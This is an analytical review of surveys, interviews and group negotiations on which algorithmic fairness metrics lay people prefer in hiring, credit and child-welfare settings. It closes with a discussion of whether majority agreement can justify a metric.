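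Only the last difference was clearly significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why a company would turn down qualified people. The wording may therefore be part of the difficulty, because equal opportunity is the same requirement whether it is described in terms of the 80% of qualified people who get an offer or the 20% who don't.

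The ranking of the rules is also less certain than the table suggests. Saha and colleagues dropped questions that didn't fit with the rest of the quiz, separately for each rule. That left four questions for equal false negative rates and seven or eight for each of the other rules, and some sets may have been harder than others.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, participants whose comments disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 on comprehension, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The link was much weaker in the second survey, with a correlation of 0.11. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see what it sacrifices, and they worry that those who understand it least may be the least likely to protest. Some people may also tick "agree" when they haven't understood a description, which would inflate approval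 of any metric that is hard to explain.

Researchers can't rely on participants to say whether they understood the question, so they need a quiz. Participants' confidence correlated with their quiz scores in the first survey (0.39) but not in the second. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. Excluding everyone who fails a quiz therefore limits the answers to people who understood the question, but it also makes the sample better educated than the public.

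### Four thousand people in four countries

*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of this kind. It surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States, matching each country's mix of age and gender. Participants read about four metrics under plain names. The metrics were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and what the researchers call quantitative parity, which requires selecting equal numbers of people from each group, however many apply. If 200 men and 100 women apply and a company hires 30 of the women, demographic parity requires it to hire 60 men, while quantitative parity requires 30.

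Participants considered three scenarios:

- A company hires salespeople. Far more men than women apply, and men have sold more on average in the past.
- A teacher gives awards for art projects and suspects that some artists have helped their children.
- A manager gives awards to sales staff. Most of the staff are men, but women have sold more on average.

For each scenario, participants rated their agreement with each metric on a seven-point scale, then said which single rule they would adopt. They could also answer that they would adopt a different rule.

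Before the scenarios, participants took a quiz with two questions on each metric. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the people who got at least five of the eight right, because the metric people chose differed significantly with their quiz score. Someone guessing at random would pass less than 3% of the time. But a person could miss both questions on equalized odds and still pass, so some of those analysed may not have understood all four metrics.

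| | China | France | Japan | US | Guessing among five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz (of 1,000) | 512 | 240 | 496 | 284 | |
| Same choice in all three scenarios | 39.5% | 34.6% | 40.1% | 30.3% | 4% |
| Same choice in exactly two | 45.5% | 50.0% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 48% |
| Three different choices | 15.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 19.3% | 48% |

The filter removed 62% of the participants, and it removed a larger share of some groups than others. In the US, 33% of white participants passed, compared with 15% of Hispanic and 12% of Black participants. Black people made up 17% of the US sample but only 7% of those whose choices the researchers analysed. The paper reports no large differences between white, Hispanic and Black Americans, but that comparison includes only 13 Hispanic and 21 Black participants.

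Participants in all four countries rated most of the metrics as suitable for the hiring scenario, though those in China, Japan and the US were slightly less keen on equal numbers. When the same participants had to choose one metric, the countries differed clearly. Equal opportunity was the most common choice in Japan and the US, while the most common choice in China depended on the scenario. French participants chose equal numbers more often than those in the other countries.

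Sasaki and colleagues conclude that no single metric can be applied globally, but the disagreement within each country is at least as striking. In the paper's charts, no option exceeds 40% in any country. If 40% is the maximum, two people picked at random from the same country would choose different options at least 64% of the time, since the highest possible rate of agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36%. A company that adopted each country's favourite metric would still not give most people their first choice, though many of them might not mind, given how many metrics they rated as acceptable.

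### How stable the choices were

Between 30% and 40% of participants chose the same rule in all three scenarios. The questionnaire had five options, so people guessing with equal probability would do this 5 × (1/5)³ = 4% of the time.

That baseline is too low if some options are more popular than others. Suppose 40% of answers go to one option, 20% to each of two others and 10% to each of the remaining two. If everyone's three answers were independent, the chance that they all matched would be

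0.4³ + 2 × 0.2³ + 2 × 0.1³ = 8.2%.

Popular options raise the total because the cube of a large share gains more than the cubes of the smaller shares lose. If no option gets more than 40% of the picks, the total can't exceed 13.6%. The observed rates are more than twice that, so chance and popularity can't explain them.

Choosing the same rule in every scenario doesn't prove that someone was following a principle. The questionnaire lists the five rules in the same order each time. If participants saw them in that order, someone who always ticked the third option would look like a committed supporter of equal opportunity.

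Most people changed their choice at least once, with no obvious pattern. In the US, 44% of participants gave the same answer for hiring and employee awards, while 46% did so for hiring and the art awards. Sasaki and colleagues had expected similar answers for hiring and employee awards, which are both about gender at work. Men had the better sales record in the hiring scenario and women had the better one in the employee awards scenario, which may have given participants who wanted women to do well a reason to switch metrics.

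Some people rejected all the listed metrics. In Japan, "a different rule" was a common answer for the art awards, and participants explained that a teacher shouldn't consider students' parents at all. Without that option, the researchers would have counted these people as supporters of one of the metrics.

### What the descriptions may have conveyed

Sasaki and colleagues link the French preference for equal numbers to universalism, the idea that all citizens are equal members of the state. But universalism could also count against any rule that sorts people into groups. Poorer understanding could also explain the preference. People with low quiz scores chose equal numbers more often, perhaps because they were guessing, and France had the lowest pass rate. French participants who passed may still have understood less than those who passed in Japan or China. Comparing people with perfect scores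 in each country would help test this explanation.

Some of the descriptions could have misled even careful readers. In the English questionnaire printed in the paper, the definition of demographic parity repeats the definition of equal numbers almost word for word, though its example is correct. The error may be only in the printed version. If participants saw the same text, some of them chose between two rules that they had good reason to think were identical.

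The description of equalized odds had a different problem. For the art awards, it told participants to "also select students who did not create award-worthy work" from both groups. Equalized odds requires only that such mistakes be equally common in both groups, so it holds even if there are none. Few people would want a teacher to reward poor work on purpose, so a participant who cared about equal error rates might well have rejected the description.

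Sasaki and colleagues note that equalized odds did better in some earlier studies, and suggest that their participants may not have distinguished it from equal opportunity. They cite Saha and colleagues as evidence that non-experts find equalized odds hard to understand. But the hardest rule in Saha and colleagues' survey was equal opportunity expressed as false negatives. Sasaki and colleagues described equal opportunity in terms of the qualified people who are selected, which is probably easier to follow and more appealing.

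### Support for counting qualifications

Smaller surveys about recruitment also suggest that people want a fairness metric to take qualifications into account. Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023), in *Human perceptions of fairness*, asked 258 people about an algorithm that decides whom to invite to job interviews. Participants considered demographic parity less fair than a more complex definition that considers whether the people invited were eligible.

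This differs from the 2019 experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, in which demographic parity fitted most people's choices about crime and cancer. The surveys don't show whether the difference comes from the subject or the method. The subject might matter because employers normally hire people for their qualifications, while a cancer diagnosis isn't based on merit. The method might also matter, because a written description that mentions eligible candidates draws attention to eligibility, which participants could easily overlook in a row of pictures. Researchers could separate these explanations by using both methods for the same hiring decision.

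Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, asked people whether they agreed with 12 statements about hiring, without asking about metrics by name. The statements were linked to six definitions of fairness: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, treating similar individuals alike, and leaving sensitive attributes such as gender out of the decision. The 51 respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes and equalizing both error rates, but were divided on demographic parity when base rates differ.

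The survey had 51 respondents, so when half of them support a statement, the sampling interval runs from about 37% to 63%. The sample is large enough to show broad support, but not small differences in popularity between statements.

The two most popular ideas can conflict. The bank that lent to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, regardless of group, approved 90% of the good payers in Group A but only 47% in Group B. To reach 90% in Group B too, it would have to know each applicant's group and approve 65 of the 80 Group B applicants with a 20% chance of repaying, while refusing everyone in Group A with the same chance.

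Burda and van Otterloo use an example dataset to make the same general point, that metrics people favour can conflict in practice. They propose turning answers to such statements into requirements for engineers, but a survey used that way also needs to ask what people would give up. Someone who agrees with both "ignore gender" and "make equally few mistakes about men and women" hasn't said what an employer should do if it can't do both.

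### Small groups that an average hides

A survey's most popular answer says little about people who care strongly about something else. The job-matching study by Yokota and Nakao used choices between models instead of descriptions, but its five clusters give an idea of how small such groups might be:

| Cluster | People | Measures with clearly positive weights | Measures with clearly negative weights |
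|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity, counterfactual fairness, sensitivity | Demographic parity |
| D | 29 | None | Accuracy, specificity, sensitivity, equal opportunity, counterfactual fairness |
| E | 22 | Demographic parity, specificity | Equal opportunity, sensitivity |

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of unhired applicants whom the model correctly rejected. The study uses "counterfactual fairness" in an unusual sense that concerns expertise, not race.

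Clusters A and B contain 89% of the participants and show no clear preference about any fairness measure. Yokota and Nakao describe the three small clusters (C, D and E) as generally concerned with fairness, but the 29 people in cluster D gave fairness measures negative or unclear weights. Only clusters C and E, with 63 people between them, gave a clearly positive weight to any fairness measure, and they disagreed about demographic parity, which cluster E favoured and cluster C counted against a model.

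Averaging the weights would hide both groups. If the 22 people in cluster E each gave demographic parity a weight of 1 and everyone else gave it zero, its average weight would be 0.03. If the 41 people in cluster C instead gave it −0.5, the average would be almost exactly zero. A developer who saw only that average would conclude that nobody cared about demographic parity.

Errors in the estimates may partly explain the clusters. Recommending someone who isn't hired lowers both a model's precision and its specificity, so it is odd that nearly everyone valued one and counted the other against a model. When two measures overlap, an estimate that is too high for one tends to be too low for the other. Random errors could therefore create two mirror-image clusters of almost equal size, much like A and B. Members of cluster D, oddly, tended to prefer less accurate models, perhaps because some of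 them misunderstood the task.

The sample also seems unusual. Almost 95% of the participants said they had developed a machine-learning model, though Yokota and Nakao recruited them from a general website for paid tasks. Either those answers are true and the participants were far from typical job applicants, or many of them answered carelessly. In both cases, 89% is a poor estimate of the share of the population that is indifferent to fairness metrics.

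Stakeholders' priorities may also depend on their role. In an earlier survey, the same two researchers randomly assigned 739 crowd workers to four stakeholder roles and asked them to rank five models. The workers' priorities fitted their assigned roles. Because the assignment was random, differences between the four groups must come mainly from the roles rather than the people in them. But people playing a role reveal what they think someone in that position should want. People who actually hold the position may want something else, particularly if their own job or freedom is at stake.

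Some participants in that survey also received information about the other three stakeholders, and it didn't change their priorities. This is weak evidence about how real stakeholders would respond to each other, because participants had nothing to gain from a compromise and nobody argued with them.

### Differences by background and politics

In the international survey, choices differed much more clearly between countries than between groups within a country. Sasaki and colleagues tested whether choices varied with gender, religion, age, education and work experience in each country, and with ethnicity in the US, for a total of 63 tests over three scenarios. Six tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and about three would be expected to by chance if none of these characteristics mattered.

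Education was significant in every scenario when the four countries were combined, with p-values below 0.0001, but within countries it was significant in only three of twelve tests, and never in France or the US. The combined result could largely reflect nationality, because the countries differ in education as well as in their choices. About 72% of the Chinese participants who passed the quiz had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 41% of the French. However, France and the US had the smallest samples after the quiz, so the survey could easily have missed moderate effects of education there.

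The stars in the paper's charts can also mislead, because a single star means only that p is below 0.5. A characteristic with no effect would still get at least one star about half the time. In the hiring scenario, religion has a star in three countries, with p-values of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.48.

In the job-matching study, some links between background and cluster depend on very few people. Yokota and Nakao report that non-white participants were 1.9 times as common in cluster D as in the whole sample. Cluster D had 6 non-white participants out of 29, when about 3 would be expected, and a random group of 29 would include at least 6 about 9% of the time. The link between cluster E and higher incomes is stronger, with 14 people out of 22 when about 7 would be expected. Neither gender nor political affiliation was notably linked to any cluster.

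In the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues, liberals and conservatives disagreed about algorithms that favour marginalized groups, but these differences were small compared with what people had in common. The researchers measured effects with partial eta-squared, which is roughly the share of variation in answers that a factor explains after setting other factors aside. For fairness ratings in hiring, the value was 0.19 for the type of algorithm and 0.02 for how much politics changed people's ratings of the different types. In the bail experiment, the corresponding values were 0.24 for the type of algorithm and 0.02 for race. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment.

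Politics was statistically significant only for hiring, and race only for bail. Politics may still affect views about bail, because liberals leaned the same way on bail as on hiring and the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. Lima and colleagues suggest that people think mainly of race when they consider injustice in the courts, but of several kinds of disadvantage when they consider hiring.

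These results also don't show that liberals and conservatives would choose different fairness metrics. The algorithm that both sides liked treated people with similar qualifications or criminal records alike. A model can do that and still have unequal approval rates, unequal error rates or both. Lima and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would think of such a model.

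## Interviews and negotiations with small groups

In an interview, a researcher can ask follow-up questions. Long sessions with a few people can reveal their reasons, the gaps they would accept, changes of mind, and ideas the researchers hadn't listed. They can also show that people who gave the same answer meant different things.

Interviews and negotiations with small groups can't show how common a view is. If 10% of a population hold a view, a random sample of 12 people has a 28% chance of including no one who holds it, and a sample of 26 has a 6% chance. The studies below didn't use random samples, and recruited mostly through universities and social media. But a single interview can show that a particular reason or misunderstanding exists.

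### What "yes" meant in twelve interviews

For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. The interviews were about an algorithm that predicts whether a child is at high risk of maltreatment, similar to one that hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used since 2016. Participants explored made-up cases on a screen and thought aloud.

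The researchers asked whether a fair algorithm should meet each of three requirements: equalized odds, demographic parity in high-risk predictions, and "unawareness", which means not using an attribute. They repeated each question for five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

Participants supported equalized odds in 66.7% of their answers, demographic parity in 43.3% and unawareness in 41.7%. Each percentage is based on 60 answers from only 12 people. Each participant gave the same answer about equalized odds for all five attributes, so the 66.7% represents 8 of 12 people, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 86%.

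The interviews also show that "yes" and "no" didn't always express different views. One participant supported equalized odds and another rejected it, but both objected to making the algorithm less accurate for one group to match another. Some participants took the question to be whether a requirement was enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether it was necessary, and others whether someone should force the algorithm to meet it. One parent wanted groups to have similar rates of high-risk predictions but thought an algorithm could be fair without them. That parent therefore answered "no" to demographic parity, which a survey would have counted as opposition.

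The question's wording may have increased support for equalized odds. It described the metric as being equally accurate at identifying low-risk and high-risk cases, and many supporters said they wanted accuracy to be high and even. Equal overall accuracy is a different requirement. The bank with a 50% cut-off met it without coming close to equalized odds.

Support for demographic parity depended on the attribute. Seven of the 12 participants wanted it for the child's gender but only three for the child's age, because several expected younger children to be at higher risk. On race, one participant feared that giving the algorithm a family's race would allow systemic racism, while another wanted the algorithm to have this information so that it could counteract bias. Both wanted to prevent racial bias but disagreed about whether including race would help, which is at least partly a factual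 question.

Some participants proposed rules that weren't among the three. One wanted each group's rate of high-risk predictions to follow its base rate of abuse in demographic data. This participant recognized that some groups may be over-reported, in which case the rule would copy the error into the predictions. Another wanted the algorithm to be most accurate for the children most at risk, which would violate equalized odds on purpose.

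Cheng and colleagues also showed participants 14 pairs of cases and asked which case, if either, deserved priority. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. At least ten would have given equal priority to two cases that differed only in race, but only six wanted the algorithm to ignore race.

### Five agreement rates from one set of rankings

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people without AI training to judge a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate, the four steps of their procedure. In an hour-long individual session, each participant explored eight metrics with a tool that showed definitions, charts and individual applicants. They then ranked their three favourites.

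| Metric | First choices | In the top three | Points (3, 2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 | 36 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Consistency | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two participants ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first, and the table counts each metric in full. The table leaves out three other metrics that one of these participants named, to be used depending on whether most applicants had good or bad credit.

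Conditional statistical parity comes first in every count, but second place depends on the counting method. Counterfactual fairness has more first choices, while consistency has more points because more people ranked it second or third. Splitting the tied votes doesn't change either order. If each tied metric gets half a vote, counterfactual fairness has five first choices and consistency has four. If each gets 2.5 points instead of three, consistency still leads by 22 to 20.

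The same rankings give very different rates of agreement:

| What the rate measures | Result | If everyone ranked at random |
|---|---|---|
| People who put conditional statistical parity first | 39% | 13% |
| People who had it in their top three | 83% | 38% |
| Pairs of people who shared a first choice | 29% | 13% |
| Pairs whose top threes had at least one metric in common | 95% | 82% |
| Pairs with the same three metrics in the same order | 3% | 0.3% |

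It would be true to say either that 95% of pairs shared a favourite metric or that 3% agreed completely. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each pick three metrics out of eight will usually share at least one by chance.

The 95% interval is about 20% to 61% for the 39% figure and about 61% to 94% for the 83% figure. If all 18 people had chosen at random, the chance of any metric getting seven or more first choices would be about 3%, so the group probably had some real preference for conditional statistical parity. Its one-vote lead over counterfactual fairness is too small to mean anything by itself.

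Nine participants put a metric for individuals first: six chose counterfactual fairness and three chose consistency. Their lower choices suggest that this split was not the only reason neither metric won. If consistency had not been an option, conditional statistical parity would have had nine first choices and counterfactual fairness still six.

Nobody put demographic parity first, although Srivastava and colleagues had matched 80% of their participants with it in the crime scenario. Sampling error can't explain such a large difference, since the confidence interval for zero out of 18 ends at about 18%. The metrics on offer could explain it, because people in the 2019 experiment who wanted equal rates among otherwise similar defendants had no metric that expressed this, and demographic parity may have been the closest match. The two studies also differed in their subject and in how they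 explained the metrics.

Luo and colleagues call their 18 participants decision subjects, but only in the sense that anyone might apply for credit, since none of them had a loan at stake. The participants were 28 years old on average, and 17 had a university degree.

### Reasons for comparing like with like

Supporters of conditional statistical parity mostly thought a lender should consider things like jobs and savings, and that comparing people with similar circumstances was fairer than comparing all men with all women. One participant objected that age can affect a person's job and credit history, so people in the same position may not have had an equal chance to reach it.

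*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same credit data, includes an example that shows why this objection matters. It compares how many of 200 applicants the model rated as good credit:

| Time in current job | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Less than 1 year, or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
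| All applicants | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

Women did about as well as men or better in each row, but slightly worse overall, because 56% of the men and 27% of the women had been in their jobs for more than four years. Conditional statistical parity treats this difference in tenure as legitimate, but someone who thinks that discrimination or unpaid care work caused it may disagree.

The metric's definition also does not specify which factor to use. The 2025 tool calculated the metric separately for job type, savings, length of employment and credit history, so the seven people who ranked it first may have wanted different comparisons.

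Supporters of counterfactual fairness said that age, gender and foreign-worker status should not influence a decision. One participant doubted that the metric was very useful, because changing these features hardly changed the model's decisions, yet a gap between age groups remained. Supporters of consistency wanted people with similar qualifications to get similar results, but five participants worried about who would decide what counts as similar.

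### Three teams, three ways to negotiate

Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six and put people with similar preferences in different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate. The teams had an hour to choose or define a metric that every member could approve. The researchers had prepared a points-based vote in case a team could not agree, but all three teams reached an agreement without it.

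Team 1 relied mainly on majority votes. It chose to look at subgroups, such as young women, rather than one feature at a time, and dropped the least popular metrics. It then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member argued that group metrics could favour one of two people with identical finances because of that person's group. Another replied that it would be selfish to care only about individual fairness. The team finally agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, and to reconsider a case using counterfactual fairness if someone complained.

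The tie depended on what the team counted. Five of the six members had conditional statistical parity in their original top three, including two who now argued for counterfactual fairness. Only three members had counterfactual fairness in theirs. A vote on which metrics members could accept might have broken the tie immediately.

In Team 2, all six members presented their favourite metrics and their reasons, and nobody changed their mind. They then tried to vote on a joint top three, but the vote failed because they would accept only a unanimous result. Yokota and Nakao's crowd workers had also kept their priorities after reading about other stakeholders. Team 2 shows that people may keep their priorities even after a discussion.

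One member broke the deadlock by suggesting conditional statistical parity for groups, followed by a metric for individuals. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric, while the sixth wanted to combine it with consistency, so the team included both. The member who made the suggestion had objected in her interview that age affects people's jobs and credit histories. She may have changed her mind or just wanted to end the deadlock.

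In Team 3's debate, three members supported counterfactual fairness and two supported conditional statistical parity, but one person on each side did most of the talking. The main speaker for counterfactual fairness argued that a lender should remove the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status before considering factors like employment. The team accepted this order and kept conditional statistical parity as the second step, with comparisons by at least age and gender.

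The sixth member of Team 3 missed the session. He had ranked conditional statistical parity first, so the sides might have been equal if he had come. One speaker also dominated each side, so it is hard to know whether the quieter members were persuaded.

### Whether a compromise is agreement on a metric

All three teams combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, but the task encouraged this result. Everyone had to approve the team's choice, and teams were free to define a new metric, so the easiest way to finish was to include both sides' favourites. The agreement across all three teams is therefore weak evidence that their members held similar views.

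The order of the two metrics can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a model does not take gender as an input. Among applicants with good savings, it approves 60 of 80 men (75%) and 22 of 40 women (55%), because more of the women have short employment histories. The model satisfies counterfactual fairness, but it fails conditional statistical parity if savings are the chosen factor.

To reach 75% for women too, the lender would have to approve eight more women. If it sets a lower cut-off for women to do this, those eight will get loans they would have been refused as men, which violates counterfactual fairness. Teams 1 and 2 rank conditional statistical parity first, which favours the lower cut-off, while Team 3's ranking favours leaving the model unchanged. Under Team 1's plan, a man who just missed the higher cut-off could then complain and demand a loan on the grounds of counterfactual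 fairness.

A lender might avoid the conflict by no longer using anyone's employment history, though this would probably make its predictions less accurate. The teams didn't have to choose between such options because they never applied their rules to a new model. Luo and colleagues also don't report that any team agreed on a threshold or decided which of the four financial factors to use.

The teams agreed on which concerns a lender should consider, and two of them also agreed on an order of priority. This is useful, but it is less than agreement on a metric that an engineer could calculate. The researchers did not ask members in private afterwards whether they preferred the compromise to their original first choice. In Teams 1 and 3, one supporter of counterfactual fairness did not have it in her top three before the session.

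### Different metrics for different features

For the 2026 study, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Participants chose which of the 20 features in the credit data to check for unfairness, rather than ranking metrics in general. For each feature they chose, they could pick any of the eight metrics or describe their own.

The researchers analysed 26 of the 30 participants, excluding four who cared about whether the model used the right information to judge if someone could afford a loan, rather than comparing its results. They also left out some answers from three others, who wanted the model to ignore certain features. Omitting those answers is questionable, because a model that ignores a feature automatically satisfies counterfactual fairness for it, and counterfactual fairness was the most common choice. Some people who chose it may have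 wanted much the same thing as these three.

Participants selected six features on average. They selected gender and foreign-worker status most often (21 people each), followed by age (20). But 15 people selected whether the applicant had registered a telephone, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a basis for a credit rating. An expert who checks only legally protected features would have missed this concern.

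The 26 participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. Because some people made many more pairings than others, it matters whether one counts pairings or people:

| Metric | Pairings (of 128) | People who used it (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 13 |
| Custom metric | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
| Consistency | 18 | 8 |
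| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
| Equal false positive rates | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Equal opportunity comes third by pairings, but two people account for 14 of its 20. More people used conditional statistical parity or consistency.

The custom metrics mostly combined metrics from the list, such as equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness. Two participants asked for equal opportunity plus equal true negative rates. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, so this combination is equalized odds, which was already on the list. It accounts for 5 of the 28 custom pairings. The others show that people want several conditions to hold at once, but Luo and colleagues didn't test whether a model could meet them.

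Luo and colleagues judged from participants' spoken explanations that they had understood the metrics, without giving them a quiz. One participant, however, thought that a model that met either counterfactual fairness or consistency would also meet the other. But a model can ignore gender completely and still approve one applicant while refusing the five most similar ones, if its cut-off falls between them. The tool also offered prewritten first-person reasons for choosing each metric, which participants may have repeated instead of giving their own.

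At the end of the session, the researchers invited participants to reconsider the order of their features, and 10 of the 26 changed it, most by moving just one feature. A survey that collected the order only once would have missed these changes, though the invitation may have prompted some of them.

Luo and colleagues counted 20 participants who used different metrics for different features and six who used the same one throughout. Their results table shows 19 and seven, and one of the seven chose only one feature. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite, with participants giving the same answer for an average of 4.4 of the five attributes (87.8%).

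These results are less contradictory than they look, because chance agreement differs between the studies. Cheng and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, and someone answering five such questions by coin toss would give their more common answer 69% of the time on average. In the 2026 study, participants used their most common metric for an average of 64% of their features, while someone choosing at random from nine options for five features would average only about 37%. Participants in both studies were more consistent than chance, but because the chance levels differ, the percentages can't show which group was more consistent.

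The questions also allowed different kinds of change. A person can support equalized odds for both age and gender in separate questions, and still prefer counterfactual fairness for age when they have to pick one metric. Of the 20 people who chose metrics for at least two of gender, age and foreign-worker status, 14 used different metrics for them, so the unusual features in the credit data aren't the main reason for the switching.

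### How large a gap people accept

Both credit studies asked participants for fairness thresholds. In the 2025 study, participants set one threshold for all the group metrics, one for subgroups and one for the individual metrics. Their limits for gaps between groups averaged 9.3 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 30. Luo and colleagues describe the thresholds as relatively strict compared with the law and usual practice, where common limits are 10% or 20%. But only nine of the 18 participants set a limit below 10%, while five chose exactly 10% and four allowed more. Participants who agreed on a metric still disagreed about thresholds, and the seven who ranked conditional statistical parity first set group limits from 0 to 30 points.

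For subgroups, the average limit was 13 points. Seven participants were more lenient than for groups, ten set the same limit and one was stricter. Some explained that a comparison involving more features should allow larger differences.

The 2026 participants set a separate threshold for each pairing, and most were much stricter:

| Pairing | People | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness for age | 5 | 6% |
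| Counterfactual fairness for telephone | 6 | 4.75% |
| Conditional statistical parity for number of dependents | 3 | 3.5% |
| Equalized odds for foreign-worker status | 5 | 3.2% |

There were exceptions, including one person who accepted 40% for gender and for foreign-worker status. The percentages also have different meanings. A 6% limit for counterfactual fairness lets the decision change for up to 6 in 100 applicants if only their age category changes, while a 3.2% limit for equalized odds caps the gap between two groups' rates. The 20% standard comes from the four-fifths rule, which limits a ratio rather than a difference.

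The instructions may have encouraged strict answers. The researchers told participants that a higher percentage meant "the more unfairness you are saying you can live with", and few people would want to say that about a lot of unfairness. Participants also didn't have to give up anything, such as accuracy or loans to people who would repay, to get a lower threshold. In the 2025 study, the researchers recorded only one person as weighing fairness against accuracy when setting a threshold. He allowed a 17-point gap between groups, more than 15 of the other 17 participants allowed.

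Strict thresholds are also hard to check on small groups. In the example with 200 applicants, only 15 women had been in their jobs for more than four years, so each woman changes the group's rate by 6.7 points. The model rated 93% of these women and 91% of the men as good credit. If it had rated one more woman as bad credit, the women's rate would have fallen to 87%, and the gap would have exceeded a 3.5% limit. A lender that adopts such a limit needs far more test cases, because in a group this small a single applicant may determine whether the model passes.

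## Whether agreement can justify a metric

Suppose a bank surveys its applicants and adopts equal opportunity, the metric most of them prefer. If a refused applicant asks why the bank uses that metric, the bank can answer that most people in its survey chose it. Whether this justifies the metric depends on why majority opinion should count. Majority opinion might be what makes a metric appropriate, or it might only be evidence that the metric is appropriate, as matching diagnoses from several doctors are evidence of a disease. Some philosophers think arguments settle the matter whatever a survey finds. Others think the bank owes people a say whether or not they know the right answer.

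### Matching people's sense of fairness

Srivastava and colleagues argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the most appropriate metric in a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. They describe their work as descriptive ethics, which is the study of what people think about morality, whereas normative ethics concerns what people should do.

Two good arguments support this view. There is no widely accepted principle for choosing between conflicting metrics, so somebody has to make a judgement. If a bank doesn't ask the public, its engineers will decide, perhaps out of habit, like the five research teams that measured gaps as differences because earlier papers had. Fairness is also an everyday idea, so a definition that hardly anyone recognised as fairness would define something else.

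"Most people judge this metric fair" doesn't imply "this metric is appropriate" unless we also assume that whatever most people judge fair is appropriate. Suppose most people in a country think it is fair for banks to lend to a married woman only if her husband signs. The premise would make this rule appropriate, and anyone who campaigned against it would be mistaken until public opinion changed. People who argue about fairness usually assume that a majority can be wrong.

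A majority may also gain from the metric it supports. Suppose Group A makes up 80% of a bank's applicants, and all applicants vote for the metric that would get their own group more loans. Group A's metric wins with 80% of the vote. If Group B made up 80% instead, its metric would win by the same margin, although nobody's chance of repaying had changed.

Judgements also depend on how researchers present the question. In the skin cancer scenario, most participants' choices matched demographic parity when they worked from pictures, but fewer than half did when they could see the size of each disparity. If popular judgement makes a metric appropriate, changing how a study displays the options could change which metric a hospital ought to use.

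Someone who thinks agreement can justify a metric can reply that only informed and impartial judgements count. That is reasonable, but few of the surveys measured such judgements, and someone has to decide which judgements qualify without simply asking the majority again. A more modest version uses opinion only to choose among metrics that already have good arguments behind them. This avoids the problem raised by the example of the husband's signature, but it still needs arguments to decide which metrics are eligible.

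### Agreement as evidence of the right answer

Even if a majority can be wrong, it may be right more often than a single person. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about this in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If the judges are independent and each has the same probability p of being right, with p above 50%, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows and approaches certainty. For an odd number of judges n, the probability that the majority is right is

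Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A crowd of judges is very reliable if its members are slightly better than a coin toss, but reliably wrong if they are slightly worse.

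A poll can't show whether the people polled are right more often than wrong. Suppose two metrics seem equally likely to be the right one, and 60 of 100 people choose the first. The odds that the first is right are then (p/(1 − p))²⁰, where p is each person's chance of being right and 20 is the lead in votes. If each person is right 55% of the time, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the first metric. If each is right 45% of the time, they are about 55 to 1 against it. Agreement is 60% in both cases, so we need separate evidence of the judges' competence to know which applies.

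Survey results cast doubt on people's competence to judge fairness metrics. Participants in Saha and colleagues' second survey got only about half marks on the quiz, and most people in the four-country survey failed theirs. Confusion between two metrics would usually weaken a majority without reversing it. But a shared bias, such as a preference for whichever metric is easiest to see in a picture, could lower each person's chance of being right below 50%.

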